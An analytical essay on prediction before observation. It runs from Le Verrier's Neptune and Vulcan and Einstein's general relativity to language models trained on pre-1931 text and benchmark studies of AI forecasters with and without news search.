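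To work out where to point a telescope, he assumed that the planet moved in the same plane as the others and was about 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. He took that distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a simple numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets. Then he looked for the orbit that would leave the smallest errors in the calculated position of Uranus. In June 1846 he predicted a longitude of about 325°, give or take 10°, and in August he refined this to 325°58′. On 23 September Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest of the Berlin Observatory compared the sky with a new star chart and found what looked like a star that was not on the chart. It was Neptune, at 326°57′, just under one degree from the prediction.

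Le Verrier predicted the planet's direction correctly but got its orbit wrong. His final calculation put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, as *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) recounts, and the English mathematician John Couch Adams, who had worked on the same problem, put it at 37. The true figure is 30. Both men also overestimated the planet's mass. A heavy planet far away pulls about as hard as a lighter one nearby, so they could infer the strength of the pull from Uranus's motion much better than they could infer the mass or distance separately. Krajnović notes that Adams's successive predictions of the planet's position ranged over more than 20°, so even an able mathematician could easily have sent observers to the wrong part of the sky.

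Mercury posed a similar puzzle. Its perihelion, the point on its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, by 5,599 arcseconds a century as seen from the Earth. The wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for most of this, and the pull of the other planets for most of the rest. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) gives the unexplained remainder as about 43 arcseconds a century. Le Verrier's figure in 1859 was 38.

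Le Verrier again trusted Newton's theory and looked for hidden matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun. The amateur astronomer Lescarbault reported seeing a planet cross the Sun, and people called it Vulcan. By 1879 there was a list of such reports going back to 1761, according to *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018), but nobody could confirm any of them.

Astronomers argued for Neptune and Vulcan in the same way. In each case they started from a trusted law and proposed an unseen body to account for a leftover error of some tens of arcseconds. In 1859 the track record even favoured Vulcan, because this kind of argument had already succeeded with Neptune.

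A better reasoner might still have doubted Vulcan more than Le Verrier's admirers did. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet of the mass then proposed, a seventeenth of Mercury's, could not have caused the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The planet would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have seen one that large since antiquity. But this rules out only a single planet, and Le Verrier also considered a swarm of small bodies, which would have been much harder to see.

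The other possibility was that Newton's law was slightly wrong. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance. The American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that if the exponent were $2+\delta$ instead of 2, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit would advance by about

$$\pi\delta$$

radians on each trip round the Sun. Mercury makes about 415 trips a century, so $\delta=0.00000016$ gives the missing 43 arcseconds. Hall could always have found a value that worked, since he chose it to fit, so this success was weak evidence for his law. Studies of the Moon's orbit later ruled it out.

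General relativity gives instead

$$\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

radians per orbit, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ are the size and elongation of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers and physicists already knew all of these, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The result is 42.98 arcseconds a century.

### What Einstein had to work with

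Einstein is often cited as a thinker who hardly needed data. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that Newton's theory faced no crisis when Einstein began to revise it in 1907. A machine that only looked for patterns in observations would therefore have had no reason to replace the theory, and might have patched it with something like the hypothetical planet Vulcan. Le Verrier did much the same, so the argument seems to apply to most physicists as much as to machines.

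Einstein did have evidence, though most of it was old. By 1907 he had special relativity and the experiments on light and electromagnetism that supported it. In special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, which conflicts with Newton's theory, where gravity acts instantly across any distance. Both theories were well supported, but they could not both be exactly right.

He also knew of a strange coincidence. An object's inertial mass $m_i$ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass $m_g$ measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling object accelerates at

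$$a=\frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity at that place. If the two masses are always equal, everything falls at the same rate. Newton's theory allows them to be equal but gives no reason why they should be. Zahavy traces the measurements from Newton, who confirmed the equality to one part in a thousand, to the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös, who reached one part in a billion.

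Suppose one theory lets the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass fall anywhere between 0 and 2, while another requires it to be exactly 1. Finding it within a billionth of 1 favours the stricter theory by about 30 bits. But this evidence supports general relativity no more than any other theory that makes the two masses equal. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler one in 1913, but it predicts that Mercury's perihelion moves in the wrong direction.

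Einstein took the equality literally. Someone inside a falling lift floats, because the lift and everything in it fall together, and so cannot tell that gravity is acting. Someone in an accelerating rocket feels a weight just like the one gravity gives. A beam of light crossing the rocket seems to curve towards the floor, because the floor accelerates towards it, so gravity must bend light too. If every object follows the same path whatever it is made of, the path may depend on the shape of space and time rather than on the object.

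To turn this into equations, Einstein needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and others had developed in the nineteenth century. In 1912 he asked his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. Within a year they had equations that were almost right, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that these would not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein published a clumsier theory instead and spent two years defending it. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, among other faults. He returned to his earlier approach, announced on 18 November that his new equations explained Mercury's motion, and published the final version a week later.

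Other physicists had the same evidence and few were looking for such a theory, so reasoning clearly made the difference. A better reasoner might also have avoided the mistake of 1913 and finished two years sooner, or seen the whole theory in 1907. But Einstein had a great deal of evidence to reason from. Newton's law summarised two centuries of astronomy, and the laws of electromagnetism thousands of experiments. Einstein could work from few new observations because other people had already made so many, unlike a mind that has seen only a falling apple. Mercury's 43 arcseconds also helped him reject one theory and trust the next, so Zahavy's claim that data did little to drive the discovery seems too strong.

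Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. But he thinks it could not have come up with those assumptions, because Einstein found them by imagining what a falling person would feel. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) discusses replies to this argument. One is that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and the quantum theory of fields, so general relativity can be found without imagining a fall. However, Einstein could not have taken this route, because physicists did not have a quantum theory of fields until the late 1920s.

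### Predictions that people forget

General relativity and the prediction of Neptune are famous because they turned out to be right. To know how far we can trust predictions made before observation, we would also have to count the equally elegant ideas that failed, and most of those are missing from popular histories.

The Titius–Bode rule for the planets' distances from the Sun looked like a deep fact about the solar system because it fitted Uranus and then the asteroid Ceres, both discovered after the rule was proposed. It put the next planet at 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Le Verrier started from that figure when he calculated Neptune's position. Neptune's distance turned out to be 30 times the Earth's, so the rule failed.

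Einstein also made a wrong prediction. In 1911 he used the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to predict how much the Sun bends starlight, and got about half the amount that his final theory gives. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to check this during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned them. If they had succeeded, the first test of his ideas about gravity would have contradicted his prediction. He had corrected it by the time other astronomers measured the bending in 1919.

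In 1917 Einstein applied general relativity to the whole universe and found that the theory did not allow it to be static, so he added a term to the equations to hold it steady. Twelve years later Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are moving away from us. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the expansion as exactly what the original equations had predicted, but this is a slight overstatement, because they also allowed a contracting universe. Someone who trusted the original equations more than Einstein did could have concluded in 1917 that the universe was probably changing size, but would have needed a telescope to learn whether it was expanding or contracting.

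A superintelligence could produce thousands of elegant theories, so how often such theories are right would matter more to its users than its best success. Historians cannot easily estimate this rate because the historical record mostly preserves theories that succeeded.

### Running history again

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a language model only on text from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a cleaner test because we know the evidence was sufficient, at least for Einstein with a few more years, so a failure would have to come from the model or its training.

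According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that the year is, say, 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when the link between that knowledge and the question is indirect. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on old text. *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (Wilkowski, 2026) gives a simple check for these models, which is to ask what a computer is. A model with a cutoff before 1914 should describe a person who does calculations.

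Einstein's first work on the link between gravity and acceleration appeared in 1907, and his paper on the bending of light in 1911. A model with a 1911 cutoff that had read both would already have the physical insight that Zahavy regards as the hard part, so the test would mostly measure whether it could find the mathematics. To test the insight itself, the training text would have to stop before 1907. The largest old-text models might miss Einstein's papers anyway, because they are trained mostly on English text and he published in German.

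To succeed, a model would have to recognise that gravity needed a new theory, as well as find the correct equation. Few people in 1911 thought it did, and anyone who asks a model for a new theory of gravity has told it where to look. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, regard the ability to pose the right question as the main skill that AI lacks in physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and give AI examples only for the first two. General relativity belongs to the third group. They also warn that AI research in physics has moved towards systems that predict very well without stating any law, such as the weather model GraphCast. Such a system might have predicted Mercury's position perfectly without showing that Newton's theory was wrong.

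### What talkie expected of the future

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the best-known old-text model, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

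To see how well talkie anticipated later events, the developers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model. Surprise here is log loss in bits, divided by the description's length in bytes, which is roughly its number of characters. An increase of only 0.2 bits per byte makes a 100-character description about a million times less probable under the model.

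Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. We would expect this from a forecaster whose knowledge becomes less useful with time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, cites earlier work showing that language models get worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger does not fix this by itself.

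But surprise is a poor measure of foresight. A sentence about a satellite contains names and phrases that nobody used in 1930, so the model's surprise would be high even if it had given space travel a high probability. A better test would compare the probabilities the model gives to rival outcomes described in similar words, such as a candidate winning or losing an election. Talkie's training data also accidentally included some later text, mostly about the 1930s and 1940s, which may partly explain why surprise rose most for the decades after that.

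Talkie's answers about the future are entertaining but hard to score. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, covered with iron railways, and steamships that take ten days from London to New York, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the model predicted a slower crossing than was possible at the time. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that talkie is not yet smart enough to work out its own cutoff date. The model's picture of the future may come largely from Victorian books.

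Asked about the prospect of a second world war, talkie predicted that none was coming, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." But it warned of "smouldering animosities" and named China and Japan as a possible source of conflict. This was a good warning, since Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, but any attentive newspaper reader of 1930 might have given it. When another user asked, the model predicted a world war in 1936. It also predicted that the Sun would have stopped shining by 1999 and that people would use flying machines for everyday travel. Because its answers are so inconsistent, someone could get an impressive prophecy by asking many times and keeping the best reply.

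Even good answers are suspect, because later text can leak into a model's training. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that contained anachronisms, but talkie still knew that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, and it knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text may get in when a library gives the wrong date for a book, or when an old book carries a preface added decades later. Conversational training can also introduce modern influence, because the developers used the modern model Claude to judge talkie's replies. After this training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in bulleted lists, like a modern website.

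The developers also trained a model with the same design on modern web pages. On average, talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. The two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic. Poor transcription of the old pages probably explains some of the remaining gap. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on machine transcriptions of old pages reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning of the machine-transcribed text raised this to 70%.

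Levine and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by showing their old-text models a few example Python programs and asking for new ones. The models solved only very simple problems, though larger models did slightly better. In the best example, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The model had never read about digital computers, so this was a real inference from new evidence, though it required only a very small step.

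Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, suggests a discovery that might be easier to make than general relativity. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon showed that electric circuits can carry out the logic that George Boole had worked out in the nineteenth century. Both halves of the idea were already in print. Sloan asked talkie whether circuits and Boole's logic might be connected, and it replied that they were not. He accepts that one question is not a fair test, since nobody had trained the model to think at length before answering. But the question also made the task easier, because naming the two subjects gives away most of the discovery.

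### A model from 1900

Michael Hla tried something closer to Hassabis's test, with an earlier cutoff. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on text up to 1900 and prompted it with the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity.

One of these puzzles concerned the light that hot objects give off. Balani and Panda explain that classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies, which is absurd. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck removed the problem by supposing that matter exchanges energy with light only in separate portions of size

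$$E=h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the light's frequency and $h$ is a constant. High-frequency light then comes in portions too large for a warm object to supply often. Balani and Panda argue that Planck had no data from which he could have drawn this idea. But he did have careful measurements of the spectrum, and found a formula that fitted them before he could explain it. Shalyt and colleagues place that formula alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as an equation that fitted the data before anyone knew the principle behind it.

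Prompting a model with the right observations makes its task much easier than Planck's. A physicist in 1900 knew of thousands of unexplained results and could not tell which ones would overturn physics. Someone writing the prompt today selects those results with hindsight, which gives the model part of the answer.

Another problem is that Hla used replies written freely by a modern language model to teach GPT-1900 to answer questions, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913*. Those replies could have introduced modern habits of thought and phrasing even if none mentioned quanta. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this in training their own model, TypewriterLM, by allowing only replies built from the words of passages written before 1913, plus a short list of common function words.

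They also compared several old-text models. In one test, they asked each model about historical events before and after its cutoff, and counted an answer as correct if it added accurate information beyond the question. Correct answers about later events suggest that later text leaked into the training data. The science questions are the harder part of a multiple-choice test for schoolchildren, on which guessing scores about 25%.

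| Model | Training text | Parameters | Earlier events known | Later events known | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | To 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| talkie | To 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | To 2025 | 4 billion | – | – | 51.6% |

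GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science. Even talkie did worse than Qwen3-4B, a much smaller modern model, although Qwen3-4B may have seen similar questions in training. If a model as weak as GPT-1900 fails to discover relativity, we learn nothing about whether the evidence of 1900 was sufficient, and if it instead produces a sentence that sounds like Planck or Einstein, luck or leakage is a more likely explanation than reasoning.

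The low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because a model that retains little of its training data will also retain little of any later text that leaked into it. TypewriterLM recalled fewer than one in four of the events it should have learned from its training data.

### Whether there is enough old text

A convincing version of the 1911 test would need a far more capable model. Levine and colleagues planned one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, for the summer of 2026. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. But in September 2026 *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest old-text models, and Wilkowski wrote in October that there was too little ready-to-use historical text to build really large ones. TypewriterLM's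 developers had only 54 billion tokens, so they trained the model on the same text more than twice. The Polish corpus of *Wieszcz-XIX* has 3.1 billion words.

An earlier cutoff leaves less text to train on, and testing whether a model could arrive at relativity also requires scientific text. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, while scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. Other researchers have avoided the shortage by choosing recent cutoffs. ChronoGPT, for instance, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so economists can test forecasts with a model that wasn't trained on the outcome. These models can help measure ordinary foresight, but they can't be used for the relativity test because their training text already covers general relativity.

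A larger training set is also harder to keep free of text written after the cutoff date. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. The catalogue may list a volume under the year the journal began, so later volumes passed a filter meant to stop at 1913. A single physics journal dated this way could include Einstein's 1915 equations in the training data of a model that is supposed to discover them.

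## Experiments that take current evidence away from AI forecasters

When talkie makes a poor forecast, it may lack evidence or reason poorly, and we can't tell which from its answers. Testing a capable modern model with and without news gives a cleaner comparison. Because the same model does the reasoning both times, the difference in score shows roughly how much the current evidence improved its forecasts.

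### Twelve models, with and without news

Forecast-Dojo offers the most detailed comparison of this kind. Ye and colleagues chose events that opened and closed on Polymarket between March and May 2026, and asked 12 models about each event on at least three dates. Without tools, a model had only the question, the rules for settling it and the date. With tools, it could also search an archive of 18.8 million news articles for those published up to the day of the forecast.

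Forecast-Dojo scores forecasts from 0 to 2, where lower is better, and giving every outcome equal odds would score 0.771. Without tools, the models' average score stayed near 0.769 as events unfolded. The woman in the sealed room would be in the same position if someone asked her about the election every few weeks. With tools, the models' average improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's timeline to 0.606 in the last third.

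Most of this improvement came when more new evidence had appeared between forecasts. Ye and colleagues estimated the amount of new evidence by counting the newly dated facts that the models recorded in their notes. Scores improved by 0.071 from one forecast to the next in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence, and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

Stored knowledge was useful even when the average score was close to that of equal odds. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's favourite outcome was correct 47% of the time, about twice as often as a random pick (23%). Even gpt-oss-120b, whose forecasts were so overconfident that it scored much worse than equal odds, picked the correct outcome 32% of the time.

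| Model | Stored knowledge ends | Score without tools | Score with tools | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 0.708 | 0.586 | 0.122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.136 |
| GLM-5 | Not stated (released February 2026) | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.106 |
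| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | 0.762 | 0.603 | 0.159 |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | 0.896 | 0.699 | 0.197 |

Across all 12 models, the tools improved the score by 0.137 on average. Access to current news can also let a weaker forecaster beat a stronger one that lacks it. With the tools, GLM-5 and two other models that anyone can download did better than GPT-5.6 Sol did without them.

A model's ability mattered about as much as its access to news. Without tools, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.246, although part of that gap reflects overconfidence. When every model could use tools to search the same archive, the gap was still 0.145. Four of the 12 models did worse with the tools than GPT-5.6 Sol did without them, though two were only slightly worse.

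### Other differences between the two settings

Ye and colleagues chose 230 events from nearly 14,000 candidates. They kept an event only if another AI model judged that the archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. They also dropped events whose market price had barely moved, and preferred forecast dates with large price movements or a lot of news. These choices are sensible for a test of research skill, but they favour the tools, because news would probably help less with a typical question, which the press may hardly have covered.

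The tools also came with much more computation. A model without them could reason at length but had to answer in a single response, while a model with them could take up to 120 rounds of research. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 137 searches, readings and calculations per forecast, which raised the cost from $0.18 to $4.45. Some of its improvement could therefore come from working longer, and Forecast-Dojo has no setting with the extra computation but no news.

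Extra computation probably explains only a small part of the improvement. The models had the same computing budget on every date, and their forecasts improved mainly when new evidence had appeared. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also found that forecasts are largely fixed before a model starts its visible reasoning. They let the model stop early on questions where it had already settled on an answer, which cut the text it generated by 30–47% without reducing accuracy. Their forecasting models were small, though, so longer reasoning may help larger ones more.

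The effect of knowledge cutoffs is harder to separate from ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model without tools, also had the most recent training data, which ran to 16 February 2026, two weeks before the earliest event in the test. Of all 12 models, it gained least from the tools. The model that gained most, gpt-oss-120b, had the oldest known cutoff. We would expect this pattern if the tools partly make up for outdated knowledge.

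But more recent knowledge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4, with a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, still did better without tools than Claude Opus 4.8, whose cutoff was about five months later. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would have to compare strong and weak models with the same cutoff.

### Bridgewater's forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater ran a similar comparison on events that had not happened yet. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents research a question independently. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the ten and searches for facts that could resolve them. A formula moves the combined forecast further from 50%, because the team found that language models give forecasts too close to it.

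For a week in August 2025, the team asked the system each night about prediction markets that were still open, and blocked its access to their prices. By 26 August, 64 of these markets had closed. On the ordinary yes/no Brier score, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The market prices scored 0.111, too close to the system's 0.100 to show which was more accurate on so few questions.

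Without search, the system would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. At least 0.11 of its error therefore came from overconfidence, which a forecaster can correct without reading any news. The system's last step, which moves forecasts away from 50%, may have contributed, since it exaggerates wrong guesses as much as right ones. A forecaster that recognised its own ignorance would have scored 0.25 or better without search, so it would have needed to improve by at most 0.15 to match the system's score with search.

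These markets also closed within days of the forecast, when the latest news matters most. The difference was much smaller on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. On its 76 questions from prediction markets, the system scored 0.085 with search and 0.116 without.

Outdated training data probably explains some of the contrast. The ForecastBench questions date from July 2024 and the live ones from August 2025. The best ready-made forecaster the team found was OpenAI's o3, whose training data ended in May 2024. A model with that cutoff would have missed less than two months of news before the ForecastBench questions and more than 14 months before the live ones.

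Alur and colleagues also compared their system with superforecasters. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the full system with search scored 0.108 (lower is better), the typical superforecaster's answer 0.111, and the typical answer from the general public 0.145. The difference between the system and the superforecasters is too small to show that either was better. On a harder set of questions about 322 busy markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market prices 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some useful information that the market prices lacked.

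The superforecasters answered in 2024. Bridgewater's team ran its system later and tried to hide everything published after the original date, so the result depends on how well the team kept that information out. Bridgewater was also testing its own system, so independent contests are better evidence of how AI ranks against people.

### Why search did not seem to help in 2024

Some earlier researchers had found no benefit from giving AI forecasters access to news. According to Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench found in 2024 that its best AI forecaster did not search, and that adding search made that forecaster less accurate. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues also found no evidence that internet access helped.

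Alur and colleagues think the early searches were too crude, because the model wrote a few queries in advance and couldn't follow up on the results. They tried this method with two commercial search services. With the worse service, the model scored 0.122 on ForecastBench, hardly better than its 0.123 without search. With the better service and the freedom to follow up, it scored 0.114. A study with a weak search system could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

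Alur and colleagues also point out that the earlier forecasters could often see the current market price, which reflects much of the news. On the 76 market questions, showing the price to a model that couldn't search improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103. They conclude that access to prices greatly reduces the effect of search.

Their own figures only partly support this. Search improved the score by 0.031 when the model could not see the price, and by 0.028 when it could. The price was useful to a model without search, but good search helped almost as much when the model also had the price. Crude searching therefore seems the better explanation for the 2024 results. Another possibility is that the models of the time were bad at using the news they found.

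### When news makes forecasts worse

More evidence never makes a perfect reasoner's forecasts worse on average, because she can ignore whatever is irrelevant. If a model forecasts worse with news than without it, its reasoning must be flawed.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 500 questions. Adding ordinary news worsened one model's Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. The news made the model slightly better at ranking events by likelihood, but it also raised the average forecast from 33% to 49%, when only 15% of the events happened. The model apparently treated almost any article on a subject as evidence that the event would happen.

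When Lu and Zhang told the model to respect base rates and gave it fewer, more relevant articles, it scored 0.184. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127, which is better than all of these scores, since lower is better. Lu and Zhang also found that false articles planted in the news archive could easily mislead the models.

Larger models make such mistakes too. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before the question appeared. Without news, one model correctly answered no when asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. It changed its answer to yes after reading excited reports of record highs. Another correct answer became wrong when a model treated headlines about possible tariffs on China as a sign that the tariffs were coming.

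In a third case, the question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to mean an academic programme whose applications usually open then, and answered correctly. With news, it answered about the Mid-America Trucking Show instead, because the show has the same initials and most of the search results were about it.

News improved most models' forecasts on finance and sport but worsened them on entertainment and technology. With news, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%, while GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so each of these changes is a difference of seven correct answers.

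GPT-5, the strongest model, did at least as well with news as without it in all six subjects, and its overall accuracy rose from 63% to 66%. The other three models each lost two to four percentage points overall. The harm from news may therefore shrink as models improve, though four models and 150 questions are too few to establish a trend.

Accuracy is more reliable here than the study's Brier scores, some of which cannot be right. GPT-4.1's reported Brier score on geopolitics is 0.40, with 88% accuracy. At that accuracy, a forecaster who gives each chosen outcome at least a 50% chance could not score worse than 0.34. The error may come from treating confidence in an answer of "no" as the probability of "yes".

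### Facts and fan talk on Reddit

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, tested how the kind of evidence matters by replacing news with Reddit discussions. They built an archive of 18 million posts and comments and asked nine small and medium-sized models about 216 Polymarket questions. The models could read only what people had posted before the forecast date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.234 to 0.179. The exception was a model that writes long chains of reasoning, which may have left it too little room for the evidence.

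The archive helped most with sport, awards and commodity prices, where people post concrete facts in the weeks before the outcome. It did most harm in entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a particular song would be number one in the American charts that week. Most songs never reach number one, so a forecast of "no" based only on the base rate is usually right. With the archive, the models found posts by fans predicting success for every plausible song and treated that enthusiasm as evidence.

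An experienced music journalist could have read the same posts without being fooled. A good reasoner would know that the posts contain little information about the charts and would stay close to the base rate.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes the archive look more useful than it would normally be. Given each question's outcome, an automatic check searched for earlier posts supporting it, and they kept only questions with strong supporting evidence. This tends to remove cases in which the crowd was confidently wrong. They also selected questions so that about half the answers were yes, although 83% of the original questions had resolved to no.

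Later posts did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers moved the forecast date for two of the models from a quarter of the way through each market's life to the end, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with the archive rose only from 61% to 63%. In Forecast-Dojo, by contrast, later forecasts were clearly better. Professional news may add more facts than forum discussion as an event approaches, or the stronger models in Forecast-Dojo may be better at picking out the facts.

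### Finding evidence and judging it

A model with a search engine can fail by missing an important article or by misreading one it has found. In April 2026, Tom Liptay and colleagues released BTF-2, a test designed to separate these two failures. According to Ye and colleagues, it gives forecasters a fixed collection of documents and records what they do. If two models read the same documents and one forecasts better, the difference must come from judgement.

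Forecast-Dojo gives some indirect evidence about both skills. Models that wrote down more newly dated facts also improved more as events went on, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The number of searches correlated much more weakly with improvement (0.31). This suggests that recognising useful evidence matters more than searching many times. But there are only 12 models, and a generally better model would probably record more facts and improve more anyway.

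A training experiment shows how badly a model can use the evidence available to it. Ye and colleagues gave the same research tools to a model with 30 billion parameters, and it scored 0.924, much worse than if it had assigned equal odds. They then trained it on examples of a larger model researching and forecasting earlier events. Its score on the test events improved to 0.749, a larger gain than the 12 models got on average from the tools. The trained model used the same news archive but made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4, so it probably improved at finding evidence as well as at judging it.

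Market prices improved much more than the models' forecasts as time passed. Between the first and last thirds of an event's life, the market's score went from 0.597 to 0.438 (lower is better), an improvement of 0.159, while the models with tools improved by 0.064. Either the models made poor use of the articles or the traders had evidence from outside the archive, which Ye and colleagues warn may well be the case. A superintelligence could make better use of the articles, but it would still need any evidence that was missing from them to close the rest of the gap.

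A model's explanation of its forecast does not reliably show which evidence it used. When Sarfati and colleagues removed influential articles from a model's prompt, the forecast often changed but the written reasoning stayed much the same. Removing evidence and checking whether the forecast changes is therefore a more reliable test.

### When the answer leaks into the test

Almost all of these studies ask about events that have already happened, because waiting for new events is slow. The model may therefore have learned the answer in training, or it may find the answer through a search that returns a page written or updated after the event.

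These leaks distort the comparison between stored knowledge and current evidence in opposite directions. Learning the answer in training makes stored knowledge look more valuable than it is, while finding it through search does the same for current evidence, because the model has read about the outcome instead of predicting it.

In an example from Alur and colleagues, a model has to predict, as of July 2024, whether the shares of Google's parent company will reach $190 by December. An ordinary search for an analysis of Google's share price turns up an article that reports the answer. Limiting the search to older pages does not fully prevent this, because websites update their articles and often date them unreliably. In Forecast-Dojo's archive, 28% of the articles carry the date when a publisher last changed them, and another 13% carry the date when a program collected them. Karkar and Chopra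 also found articles from after their date limit in their search results and had to remove them.

To measure the problem, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results and then checked a sample of 502 by hand. They estimated that about 1.65% of all results revealed something from after the forecast date. As a harsh test, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags. The average Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. This is reassuring, although the automatic check missed nine of the 25 real leaks in the sample.

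Two methods protect better against leaks. The Reddit archive in Hindcast keeps each post as it was when it was captured, so later edits can't reveal the outcome. Bridgewater's live test is safer still, because nobody knew the answers when the system made its forecasts. Leaks therefore can't explain the large gap between the system's scores with and without search, although the test covered only 64 markets.

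### Predicting the results of experiments

News helps little in predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has reported. A forecaster has to rely mostly on what earlier research implies, so an AI trained on much of that research might have an unusually large advantage in science.

In BrainBench, a well-known test from 2024, language models and neuroscientists chose between two versions of a recent paper's summary, one of which had altered results. The models picked the real version 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%, which suggests that the existing literature contained clues that the experts missed. But each summary also described the background and methods, and the researchers had written it knowing how the experiment turned out. Choosing between two given results is also much easier than predicting a result from scratch.

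Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 and turned each into several kinds of question. One kind listed four methods that might produce an advance and asked which one scientists had used. For advances published after its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

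GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to propose a method instead of choosing from a list. Its proposals scored 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the real method, but they scored higher on whether they could work.

On yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 53% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is bad at judging what science will achieve. But GPT-5.4 did no better on advances published before its cutoff, when the answer could have been in its training text, so the questions must be difficult for some reason besides the future being unknown.

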